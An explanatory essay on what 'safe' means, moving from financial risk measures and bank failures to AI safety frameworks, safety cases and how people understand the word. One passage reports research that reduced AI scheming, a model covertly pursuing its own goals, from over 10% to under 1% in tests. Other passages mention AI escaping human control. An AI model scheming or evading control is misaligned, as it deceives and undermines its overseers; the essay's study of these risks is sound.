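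A trader can also exploit value at risk by selling insurance against an unlikely event. Suppose the event has a 0.5% chance of happening. Her value at risk at 99% is 0 whether the payout would be 1,000 or a million, so she can sell more insurance and collect more premiums without raising it. Her expected shortfall at 97.5%, however, is 200 for a payout of 1,000 and rises in proportion to the payout.

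### The Basel rules

The Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. From 1996 it let banks use their own models to calculate the capital for their trading, based on value at risk at 99% over ten days. That capital proved too small in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) criticized value at risk for, among other things, giving banks an incentive to take on "tail risk", the risk of rare but very large losses. The supervisors agreed to replace value at risk with expected shortfall at 97.5%.

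This changes very little for an ordinary portfolio. If losses follow a bell curve, value at risk at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. The requirement rises mainly for portfolios like the insurance seller's.

A better measure doesn't help if the distribution behind it is wrong. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If price moves followed a bell curve, we wouldn't expect even one that large in the lifetime of the universe. The standard deviation far more likely came from calm years, and expected shortfall from the same model would also have been much too low. So the Basel Committee also required banks to calibrate their models to a period of severe stress. It dropped the assumption that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, which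 had proved false in the crisis, and assigned positions periods of up to a year. If daily price changes are independent, a position that takes a year to sell has about five times the standard deviation of one that takes ten days.

For securities made from pooled loans, the supervisors doubted that the banks' models could capture the risk at all, so they decided that banks should use a standard formula instead.

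Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. A supervisor can test a 99% value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, which should be two or three a year. Testing an expected shortfall means estimating the average size of rare losses, and one loss larger than any in the record can change that average a great deal. The Basel rules therefore still use value at risk to test whether a bank's model works.

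The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, the revised standard of 2019, kept expected shortfall, but by December 2026 the United States, Britain and the European Union had not finished switching to it. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), which would replace value at risk in American rules. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that the Fed's vice chair for supervision told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote that month.

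According to HM Treasury, most of the new capital rules in Britain start on January 1, 2027, but the rules for banks' own market-risk models start a year later. Until then, banks keep their existing permissions, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) explains.

The EU has chosen to soften the rules for three years from January 2027, unless its Parliament or member governments object. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls this a delay. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes temporary amendments, including a multiplier that offsets the extra capital for banks that the new rules would hurt. The Commission says European banks should not face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, but it doesn't claim that value at risk is a better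 measure.

Many banks may avoid choosing a risk measure by using the standard formula instead of their own models. The Bank of England notes that the formula is simpler but usually requires more capital. Even so, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage banks to use their own models.

### How AAA mortgage securities failed

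Most investors rely on a credit rating rather than calculating an expected shortfall. A credit rating is a grade that an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) gives to a debt according to how likely the borrower is to pay. Before 2008, the agencies gave the highest grade, AAA, to thousands of securities made from risky mortgages.

A pool of risky loans can support a much safer security if some investors agree to take losses first. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver gives a simplified example with five mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. The owner of the safest slice loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the probability of that is

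0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

If the loans are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them default or none does, the slice has a 1 in 20 chance of a loss. That is 160,000 times the chance if the loans default independently, although each loan is equally risky in both cases.

Real mortgages fall in between, and even a moderate link between them makes it much more likely that all five default. Suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, in which case each loan has a 32% chance of default. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. The average is still 5% per loan, but all five default about once in 3,000 cases, a thousand times as often as they would if the defaults were independent. A fall in house prices is a common-cause failure, like the flood that disables both pumps.

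Banks then pooled the lower slices of many mortgage deals into *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), cut the new pool into slices, and got AAA ratings for most of it. A nationwide fall in house prices would hit all those lower slices together, so pooling them gave much less protection than pooling the original loans had.

How badly the ratings failed depends on the harm that one counts.

| What is counted | Securities | Result |
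|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | Mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 | 83% |
| Defaults | CDO slices that S&P rated AAA | about 28%, against a forecast of 0.12% over five years |
| Money lost by the end of 2013 | AAA mortgage securities without government backing, issued up to 2008 | 2.3% on average |

The first figure comes from Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, and the second from Silver, who used S&P's own figures for the defaults. Defaults on the CDOs were more than 200 times as common as S&P had forecast. The third comes from a study of the whole market by economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), who concluded that the agencies had misrated AAA mortgage securities only modestly. Their study covers slices of the original mortgage pools, whose top slices were better protected than those of CDOs.

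An average loss of 2.3% is a poor result for the highest grade, but it is far smaller than the 83% downgrade rate suggests. The 2.3% loss applies to investors who could wait. In early 2009, an index of AAA securities made from subprime mortgages of 2006 and 2007 fell below 40 cents on the dollar. A bank that had to sell then, or had to show its creditors what its assets would fetch, was ruined, even though the securities later paid most of what they owed.

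The economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford pointed out in 2009 that the top slices of such pools default mainly when the whole economy is in trouble. If ratings are based on the probability of default, a bond that fails at random gets the same grade as an equally default-prone bond that fails only in a depression. The second bond is more dangerous to own, because in a depression an investor may also have lost her job and the value of her shares.

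### Debt that nobody needs to investigate

Economists also use the word "safe" in a narrower sense. Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström describe a *safe asset* as debt that people accept at face value without investigating it, which makes it useful as money. For example, someone who takes a bank deposit or a Treasury bill as payment doesn't first study the bank's loans or the government's budget.

Suppose a borrower owes 80 and has pledged a house normally worth 100. The house has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that would cut its value to 60 and leave the lender with a loss of 20. If an inspection costs 1, nobody inspects, because the expected loss is only 0.2, and the debt is easy to sell. If bad news raises the chance of a defect to 10%, the expected loss rises to 2 and an inspection is worth paying for. A buyer who can't inspect then has to worry that better-informed buyers have already rejected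 the debt, and may refuse to buy it at any price near 80.

In this example, people start to investigate when the chance of a defect passes 5%, so trading changes suddenly even if the risk rises gradually from 4% to 6%. Unlike a bridge, a safe asset is safe partly because people judge it to be, since a holder can sell it at face value only as long as other people also accept it without asking questions. Gorton argued that banks had been using AAA mortgage securities in this way, as collateral for overnight loans, and that the panic of 2007 began when lenders started to question them.

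Three cases since then have turned on the gap between what a borrower or fund had promised and what holders believed they had.

### The Reserve Primary Fund

Money-market funds lend to governments and companies for short periods, and American ones traditionally kept their price at $1 a share. No government insured them, and the funds had to warn in their prospectuses that an investor could lose money, but many savers treated them like bank accounts.

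The Reserve Primary Fund had about $62 billion in September 2008, including $785 million in debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. When Lehman went bankrupt on September 15, the fund lost a little over 1% of its assets, but shareholders who withdrew at $1 a share left that loss to those who stayed. If a fund loses 1.2% and half the shareholders then withdraw in full, the rest have 97.6 cents a share. Everyone therefore had a reason to withdraw before the others. On September 16 the fund cut its share price to 97 cents, and it soon stopped paying withdrawals. Within days, investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds, and the Treasury guaranteed those funds.

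Shareholders eventually got back about 99 cents on the dollar. For many, the worst harm was the wait for money they had expected to use that week. Measuring only the final loss leaves out the harm caused by this delay.

The fund's price had also never moved, so a measure based on past price changes would have put its risk at zero. European regulators adopted such a measure in 2010 for a short disclosure document given to ordinary investors in funds. The document placed each fund in one of seven classes according to how much its price had varied, usually over the past five years. The lowest class was for funds with a yearly standard deviation below 0.5%, and the rules required a warning that this class does not mean a risk-free investment. In 2023, most funds for ordinary investors in the EU switched to a newer document, which still has seven classes but assigns them partly by value at risk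 at the 97.5% level.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its assets had almost no default risk. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term Treasuries and government-backed mortgage bonds while interest rates were very low. The issuers never missed a payment, but their promise to pay fixed sums on future dates did not guarantee the bonds' market price before then.

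When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Take a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, and suppose the market rate rises to 4%. A buyer will now pay

1.5/1.04 + 1.5/1.04² + … + 101.5/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 80

The owner has lost a fifth of the bond's value even though the chance of default has not changed. If she can wait ten years, she will still get her 100 back, though she will have earned less than the market rate.

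The bank could wait for its bonds to mature only if its depositors left their money in. At the end of 2022, it valued the bonds it said it would hold to maturity at $91 billion in its accounts, but they would have sold for about $76 billion. The difference was nearly as large as its shareholders' equity. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of other bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

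The capital rules had given Treasuries a risk weight of zero, which is reasonable for default risk but does not cover interest rate risk. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposals would make banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets count most "accumulated other comprehensive income" in their capital. This item includes unrealized gains and losses on bonds that a bank might sell. Silicon Valley Bank was in this size range, but the change would have captured only about $2.5 billion of its unrealized losses. The other $15 billion was on bonds that it had said it would keep.

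### Are US Treasuries still safe?

When share prices fall sharply, investors usually buy Treasuries, which pushes up Treasury prices. In April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and shares fell. At first Treasuries rose as usual. But within about a week the yield on ten-year Treasuries went from around 4% to around 4.5%, which cut their price by about 4%, and the dollar fell as well. In May, Moody's took away the US government's top rating, as S&P had done in 2011 and Fitch in 2023.

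Some economists took this as a sign that Treasuries were losing their special status. When a currency and its government's bonds fall together in a crisis, foreign investors are usually leaving, and the pattern is more typical of poorer countries with heavy debts. Others blamed hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money and had to sell quickly. A similar sell-off had happened in March 2020, and Treasuries kept their status after the Federal Reserve bought large quantities of them. The ten-year yield was back near 4% by the autumn of 2025. This recovery fits the second explanation better, but it doesn't show how investors would behave in a worse crisis.

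Part of the disagreement is about which harm a safe asset should protect against. The US government borrows in a currency it can create, so it would default only if Congress refused to let it pay. It has never promised that the dollars will keep their purchasing power, or that its bonds will rise when shares fall. In 2022, well before the tariffs, consumer prices rose by 6.5%, and ten-year Treasuries lost about 18% while shares also fell.

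As with Roy's two funds, which Treasury is safer depends on what its owner has to pay and when. For a family that needs its savings to buy a house next month, a one-month bill is about as safe as anything can be, while a thirty-year bond could lose several percent before the purchase. For a pension fund that owes a fixed number of dollars in thirty years, a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end is safer, because it will provide exactly the sum owed, however much its price moves before then. If the fund bought one-month bills instead, it would have to reinvest about 360 times at interest rates that nobody can predict.

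## Calling an AI system safe

Like the county with its bridge, a company that wants to release an AI model must say which harms count, estimate their probability, allow for error and compare the result with a limit. It can do most of this for a self-driving car, because the car does one job and anyone can count its crashes. But a general-purpose model, like the ones behind chatbots, has no single job. It might correct a student's essay, keep a company's accounts and help a criminal write phishing emails. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and firms that build products on it may not control when it changes. A good safety record may therefore belong to a version no longer in use.

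### More than a low average error

Training traditionally means searching for the model with the lowest average error on a set of examples:

average error = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_m) / m

Here m is the number of examples, and each L is a penalty for how far the model's answer was from the right one. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argued that a low average is not enough for safety, which he defined as minimizing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. (By "risk" he meant expected harm. He took the definition from work by Möller and Hansson, who count uncertainty as part of safety.)

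Suppose a hospital can choose between two diagnostic models. The first is wrong for 1% of patients with common diseases and 40% of patients with a rare one. The second is wrong for 2% of both groups. If 1% of the training examples are of the rare disease, the first model has an average error rate of 1.39% and the second 2%, so training favors the first. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare disease, the first model would be wrong for 20.5% of patients and the second still for 2%.

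In this example the developer can at least measure the 40%. If the training data include nobody with the rare disease, the error rate is unknown, and the model's answers depend on assumptions built into it. Its confidence can be high even in a region where it has no data. Varshney recommended always sending such unusual cases to a human. He also noted that an average means less to a doctor who will use the model on a handful of patients than to a website that makes billions of predictions.

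His definition calls for minimizing risk and uncertainty, but it doesn't specify when to call a model safe or how much extra risk is worth accepting to reduce uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, left the acceptable level of risk to society, which tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens on commercial aircraft.

### A growing list of harms

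Varshney counted an outcome as a harm only if it was severe enough. In his view, a web portal that chooses the wrong news story to show does not create a safety hazard. Many researchers would now disagree. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how safety concerns have come to include anxiety, isolation and compulsive use caused by algorithms that choose what people see.

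Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' usual definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread "vertically" to milder harms, such as low mood, and "horizontally" to new kinds of harm, such as biased hiring, damage to democracy and human extinction. Extinction is an odd example of a new kind of harm, since killing everyone is already a harm to health. They include it because people who worry about existential risk also fear outcomes in which humanity survives but loses control of its future.

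They take no position on whether the change is progress. A longer list makes assessors look for harms they would otherwise miss and forces anyone who calls a system safe to say what it is safe from. It has also caused quarrels. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A chatbot that never helps anyone build a weapon but leaves some lonely users worse off can count as safe under one list and unsafe under another.

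### Capabilities in place of probabilities

For the most severe harms, the leading developers mostly use *capability thresholds* rather than estimating the probability of harm. These are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI, whose threshold for AI self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months.

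In their April 2026 review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues object that such thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible. In the terms used for the bridge, a dangerous capability is a hazard rather than a risk. A model that can break into computer networks poses a much larger risk if anyone can download it than if only twenty vetted security firms can use it, but a threshold based on capability alone does not distinguish the two cases.

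Capability thresholds have a reasonable defense. A model that can't design a weapon can't design one for any terrorist, however many there are. A company can also test a model's abilities before release, whereas it can't wait for catastrophes to happen so it can count them. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, users may later give it more computing time, more attempts or better tools. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover such errors, but companies often leave it out.

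Some researchers estimate the risk using something like an event tree. They split an attack into steps, estimate each step without AI, and estimate how much an AI model helps. Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $3 million a year. Researchers have built nine such risk models for cyberattacks. The inputs are much harder to find for an AI system escaping human control, because there is no history of losses to draw on.

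### Marginal risk

The extra $2 million in this example is the model's *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline case. Developers often use marginal risk to justify a release, but their baselines differ. Suppose the company has a new model that would bring the yearly loss to $3.3 million.

| Baseline | Yearly loss in the baseline case | Marginal risk of the new model |
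|---|---|---|
| No AI | $1 million | +$2.3 million |
| The company's previous model | $3 million | +$0.3 million |
| A rival's model with weaker safeguards | $4 million | −$0.7 million |

The last row can be the right comparison if criminals would otherwise use the rival's model. The county reasoned the same way when it compared its bridge with the detour. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6.

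Developers can also lower everyone's standards by comparing themselves with rivals. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and Anthropic might then reduce its own safeguards. Each company could be right about its own contribution while the total risk from all of them kept growing. European transport regulators also use a relative test, but theirs requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

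### The missing risk limit

Stelling and colleagues examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found that none stated a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity. A few came close by specifying severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI named more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept, so a reader can't tell whether a 1 in 10 chance per year would stop a release.

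The laws that refer to these policies don't set a maximum probability either, whereas aviation has a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The EU's Code lets a company describe a risk as "moderate", or as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, and choose its own limit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but sets no maximum probability for one.

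Even if each harm had its own limit, a model might pass separate tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation and still pose too much risk overall. Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies usually don't explain how to combine these risks. It isn't obvious how to add deaths to lost privacy.

### Safety cases

Some developers propose to justify a release with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. For AI, the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model is unable to cause a given harm, safeguards would stop it if it tried, or it is unlikely to try.

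Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Aerospace engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and use it to record how they removed or reduced each hazard. AI researchers mostly start theirs once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. They want developers to record, for example, what they did about dangerous material in the training data, as well as whether the finished model refuses to repeat it.

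They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But that figure is a rate of misbehavior in tests. Comparing it with a risk limit would also require knowing how often similar situations arise in use and how much harm would follow.

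Extinction raises a different problem. Feakins and colleagues write that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing it, the severity appears to be infinite, and they suggest ALARP as a way out. ALARP helps little here, because if the harm really were infinite, no precaution could cost grossly more than it was worth, and the company could never stop adding them. Counting only the people now alive makes the harm finite. At the £2 million per death that British departments use, preventing 8 billion deaths is worth £16 quadrillion, so reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth £16 billion. An ALARP test based on these figures would require enormous spending. It would also require estimating tiny changes in probability, which no current method can do.

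Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit AI at all. A safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and a persuasive one may make people feel safer than they are. Those would be reasons to read it skeptically, but a company that releases a model without a safety case has the same unknown dangers and has written down less of its reasoning.

### A 50% chance of a billion deaths

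In 2022, Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a number on "safe". Following the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, he called an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, "safe" if releasing it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. This definition limits the height of an F-N curve at only one point, so an AGI that was certain to kill 900 million people would count as "safe".

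Soares did not claim that most people would accept such odds. He and Yudkowsky thought an AGI built with existing methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so they believed nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the probability below certainty. Soares compared the problem to finding a circuit that uses randomness and gives the right answer 51% of the time. Such a circuit is easy to improve, because the majority answer from 10,000 runs will be right about 98% of the time. Similarly, he argued, anyone who could get the chance of disaster from a powerful AGI down to 50% could probably get it much lower.

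The word "powerful" matters because a weak system passes the test trivially. Soares wanted an AGI capable of ending the period in which somebody else might build a deadly one. He also disliked the label "AI safety", partly because some people took it to imply that nobody should ever take a risk, even for a large benefit.

He rejected proof as the standard because he doubted that anyone could prove much about the relevant systems. Feakins and colleagues similarly expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks. Better theorem-proving software would not be enough, because someone would still have to express "this will not kill a billion people" as a precise statement about the system and the world around it.

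A commenter asked Soares whose 50% this was, and whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with small random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people. If the 50% is a chance, like a coin toss at each deployment, the probability is 25%. If it is a degree of belief about whether the design has a fatal flaw, the probability is close to 50%, because the two AGIs probably either share the flaw or both lack it. The second reading fits better, since Yudkowsky had asked for "justifiable cause to believe" that the AGI would not kill everyone.

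That reading weakens the comparison with the circuit, because repetition doesn't help when every copy has the same flaw. The developer would have to find out whether the flaw exists, as the company could by inspecting its new plant design. Soares may still be right that people who understood an AGI well enough to reach 50% could go further, but the mathematics of random circuits doesn't show that they could.

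### A model, a company and a decade

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). He also said the risk from current models was low. The two statements are compatible because the first covers everything that any company might build in a decade. Hubinger's main fear is superintelligence created by AI systems that improve themselves.

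A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, a hundred times the most that Britain's safety regulator tolerates for a member of the public. Hubinger thinks the risk isn't spread evenly, so a low figure for this year's models is little reassurance about later ones. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds the condition "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger meant it as a condition, his overall estimate would be lower, and how much lower depends on how likely he thinks those safeguards are.

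Two months later, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. Soares was among them. The signatories object to the company's conduct, saying that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it and that it has weakened its safety pledges. They give no failure rate for any Anthropic model, and a low rate would not answer their complaint. A person could sign the statement and still consider the company's current chatbot safe to use.

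The same month, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources. The article is evidence of what well-placed people think, but outsiders can't learn from it which harm those people have in mind or how probable they consider it. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can still write code and run experiments inside the company, and a safety case that covers only public release would not apply to that work.

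## What people understand by "safe", and how to report a verdict

When an engineer calls a bridge safe, she usually means that the risk of collapse is below some limit, but a driver may hear a promise that the bridge cannot fall. Experts often blame such misunderstandings on a public that treats safety as all-or-nothing. If the experts are right, a relative verdict misleads most of the people who hear it, and the savers who treated money-market funds like bank accounts made a typical mistake. Research on ordinary language suggests that the experts are wrong, but surveys about chemicals suggest that they are at least partly right.

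### How people use the word

In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied how people use "safe", "secure" and "risky". According to *Risk, language and discourse*, the doctoral thesis that includes the study, their examples came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of speech and writing. People often used all three adjectives in the comparative, as in "safer" and "riskier", which Boholm and colleagues took as evidence against treating the concepts as all-or-nothing. They also found that "safe" has several senses, which would make a single definition extremely difficult. For example, the word means different things in "a safe ladder", "a safe bet" and "a safe seat in parliament".

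Specialists usually define "risk" with numbers, but Boholm and colleagues found that other people rarely attach numbers to it. Someone who says one street is safer than another is ranking the two, and may not have a probability in mind for either.

Comparatives such as "safer" show that people rank things by safety, but not that they would call something safe while they thought it still carried some danger. People also say that one glass is fuller than another, or one line straighter, although "full" and "straight" describe an end point that a glass or a line either reaches or doesn't.

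### What toxicologists and the public think about chemicals

The main evidence for the all-or-nothing view comes from surveys that asked toxicologists and the public the same questions. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes the first survey, which they published in full in 1992 (Neil was then called Kraus). The survey covered 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon.

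Toxicologists learn early that harm depends on dose, and that any substance is harmful in a large enough amount. The Portland residents paid much less attention to dose. They tended to view chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and to think that even a small exposure to a carcinogen was almost certain to harm them. Fewer than half recognized that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer, and in a later national sample fewer than a quarter did. Forty percent said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals.

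In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated much of the survey in Canada with 150 toxicologists and a national sample of 1,506 members of the public. The table gives the toxicologists' responses to three statements about dose.

| Statement | Toxicologists who disagreed | Toxicologists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals are either safe or dangerous, with no in-between | 94% | 5% |
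| A person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day | 84% | 11% |
| "If even a tiny amount" of a carcinogen were in my tap water, I wouldn't drink it | 75% | 19% |

The Canadian public, like the Portland residents, was much less sensitive to dose than toxicologists were. The two groups also differed over animal tests. When asked about chemicals in general, 66% of toxicologists and 60% of the public agreed that an animal's reaction reliably predicts a human's. But only 51% of toxicologists agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can be expected to cause it in humans, compared with 82% of the public. Most people seemed to need no further information once a chemical was linked to cancer.

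These results are about chemicals, though, and people may think differently about other dangers. Even among chemicals, the Portland residents understood that dose matters for prescription drugs, and about 70% of the American public agreed that a 1 in 10 million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical was too small to worry about. Anyone who agrees with that accepts that a real risk may not matter, which is hard to reconcile with a purely all-or-nothing idea of safety.

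Refusing the tap water is also poor evidence of a misunderstanding. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a British survey of 312 toxicologists, in which 91% rejected the idea that exposure to a carcinogen probably leads to cancer. Yet more than a quarter of them would not drink water that contained a carcinogen, even at levels too low to concern a regulator. Presumably they knew the risk was tiny and thought avoiding it would be very little trouble.

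The statement about safe and dangerous chemicals doesn't mention a dose either. Someone who agrees with it may be thinking about the hazard instead of the risk. Whether a substance can cause cancer is close to a yes-or-no question, while the probability that it will do so depends on how much people take in.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) commissioned two studies of how people use the words "risk" and "hazard". According to BfR's *"Risk" or "hazard"?* (2010), its own scientists distinguish between them, but lay people, companies and campaign groups normally don't. If an official says a food additive is "carcinogenic, but the risk is low", people who treat the two words as synonyms hear a contradiction. BfR also found that some organizations deliberately chose whichever word made a danger sound smaller or larger. In a later guide, BfR notes that a European regulation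 in force since 2021 calls for a better explanation of the difference.

### "Safe" compared with "clean"

A linguistic account of "safe" could reconcile the corpus study with the surveys. Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, divide many pairs of opposites into a "total" adjective, which describes the absence of something, and a "partial" one, which describes its presence. "Clean" is total because it means free of dirt, and "dirty" is partial because some dirt is enough to make a thing dirty. They class "safe" as total and "dangerous" as partial. One sign of the difference is that "almost safe" and "slightly dangerous" sound natural, whereas "almost dangerous" and "slightly safe" sound odd.

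On their account, a thing is safe if its danger is no greater than what counts as zero in the context. Just as a knife clean enough for a kitchen may not be clean enough for surgery, a ladder that is safe for an adult changing a light bulb may not be safe in a school playground. A thing can also be neither safe nor dangerous. Their example is a bumpy road that is certainly not safe, but that a careful driver could cope with.

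Linguists disagree about how strict words like "safe" and "clean" are. Rotstein and Winter consider the sentence "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner than the blue ..." consistent, because "clean" can cover a range of cleanliness beyond the point where dirt stops mattering. The linguist Christopher Kennedy argued in 2007 that "clean" means as clean as possible. If so, the sentence contradicts itself, and "my hands are clean" is never strictly true, though people say such things anyway and listeners understand that they are speaking loosely.

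In *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, Siu argues against Kennedy that "clean" means close enough to perfectly clean by some standard, and asks whose standard that is. The sentence "Mary believes that both towels are clean but that the red one is ..." attributes a coherent belief to Mary. It might mean that she thinks the towels meet the speaker's standard, or her own, which the speaker may not know. "The engineer believes that the bridge is safe" has the same two readings, so a driver who hears it can't tell whether the bridge would meet the driver's own standard.

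The standard can't shift without limit, however. Siu describes an experiment in which the linguist Kristen Syrett and colleagues showed people pairs of objects and asked for one of them. When asked for "the long one", people handed over the longer object even if they had judged both to be short. When asked for "the full one", they objected if both jars were only partly full, but accepted the request if one jar was full and the other about two-thirds full. If "safe" behaves like "full", somebody asked for "the safe ladder" when both ladders are rotten should object instead of picking the less rotten one.

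This would explain why "safe" sounds absolute even though people talk about degrees of safety. Calling something safe implies that it has no danger worth counting, but which dangers count depends on the speaker and the situation. A toxicologist and a Portland resident can mean the same thing by the word and still disagree about a pesticide, because the resident counts traces that the toxicologist ignores. The same resident may ignore the small risks of a prescription drug. The explanation fits both sets of findings, but it is still a hypothesis because the surveys asked people what they believed about chemicals, not what they meant by "safe".

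The choice between "safer" and "more dangerous" may also affect what people infer. Rotstein and Winter note that "the red shirt is dirtier than the blue shirt" suggests that both are dirty, while "cleaner" doesn't suggest that both are clean. By analogy, an official who says that cycling is more dangerous than walking may lead people to think that walking is dangerous too. "Walking is safer than cycling" gives the same ranking without suggesting that walking is dangerous.

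### Paying to remove a risk completely

People also place a special value on reducing a risk to zero. In 1987, the economists W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber reported how much more consumers would pay for a less dangerous insecticide. The ordinary product cost $10 a bottle and caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 child poisonings for every 10,000 bottles sold. The table shows what parents would pay to reduce both numbers in steps.

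| Reduction in each kind of poisoning, per 10,000 bottles | Extra that parents would pay per bottle |
|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.84 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.54 |
| From 5 to 0 | $5.71 |

Each step prevents the same number of poisonings, but parents valued the last step three times as much as the first and more than ten times as much as the second. Going from 15 to 5 prevents twice as many poisonings as going from 5 to 0, but parents valued it less than half as much. A regulator who followed these preferences would spend money eliminating small risks when the same money could prevent more poisonings elsewhere.

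The parents had some good reasons, though. A parent who buys the harmless bottle can stop locking the cupboard, but one who buys the bottle with five poisonings must take almost the same precautions as before. Removing the hazard also means that parents no longer have to trust anyone's estimate of the risk, which is one advantage of inherently safe design. These reasons justify paying extra for the last step, but only if the risk really is zero and the replacement doesn't introduce a new one.

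Measures that remove one risk often introduce another. *Understanding Hazards and Risks* gives the example of chlorination, which cities began using early in the twentieth century to kill the organisms in drinking water that cause typhoid. The chlorine also produces chloroform and other carcinogens. A city could eliminate that cancer risk by ending chlorination, but typhoid could return unless the city disinfected its water another way. Many people nonetheless think that society can remove risk altogether. Krewski, Slovic and colleagues (1995), in *Health risk perception in Canada II*, found a widespread belief among the Canadian public that a risk-free environment was achievable, though only 20% of the Canadian toxicologists agreed.

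### What expected deaths leave out

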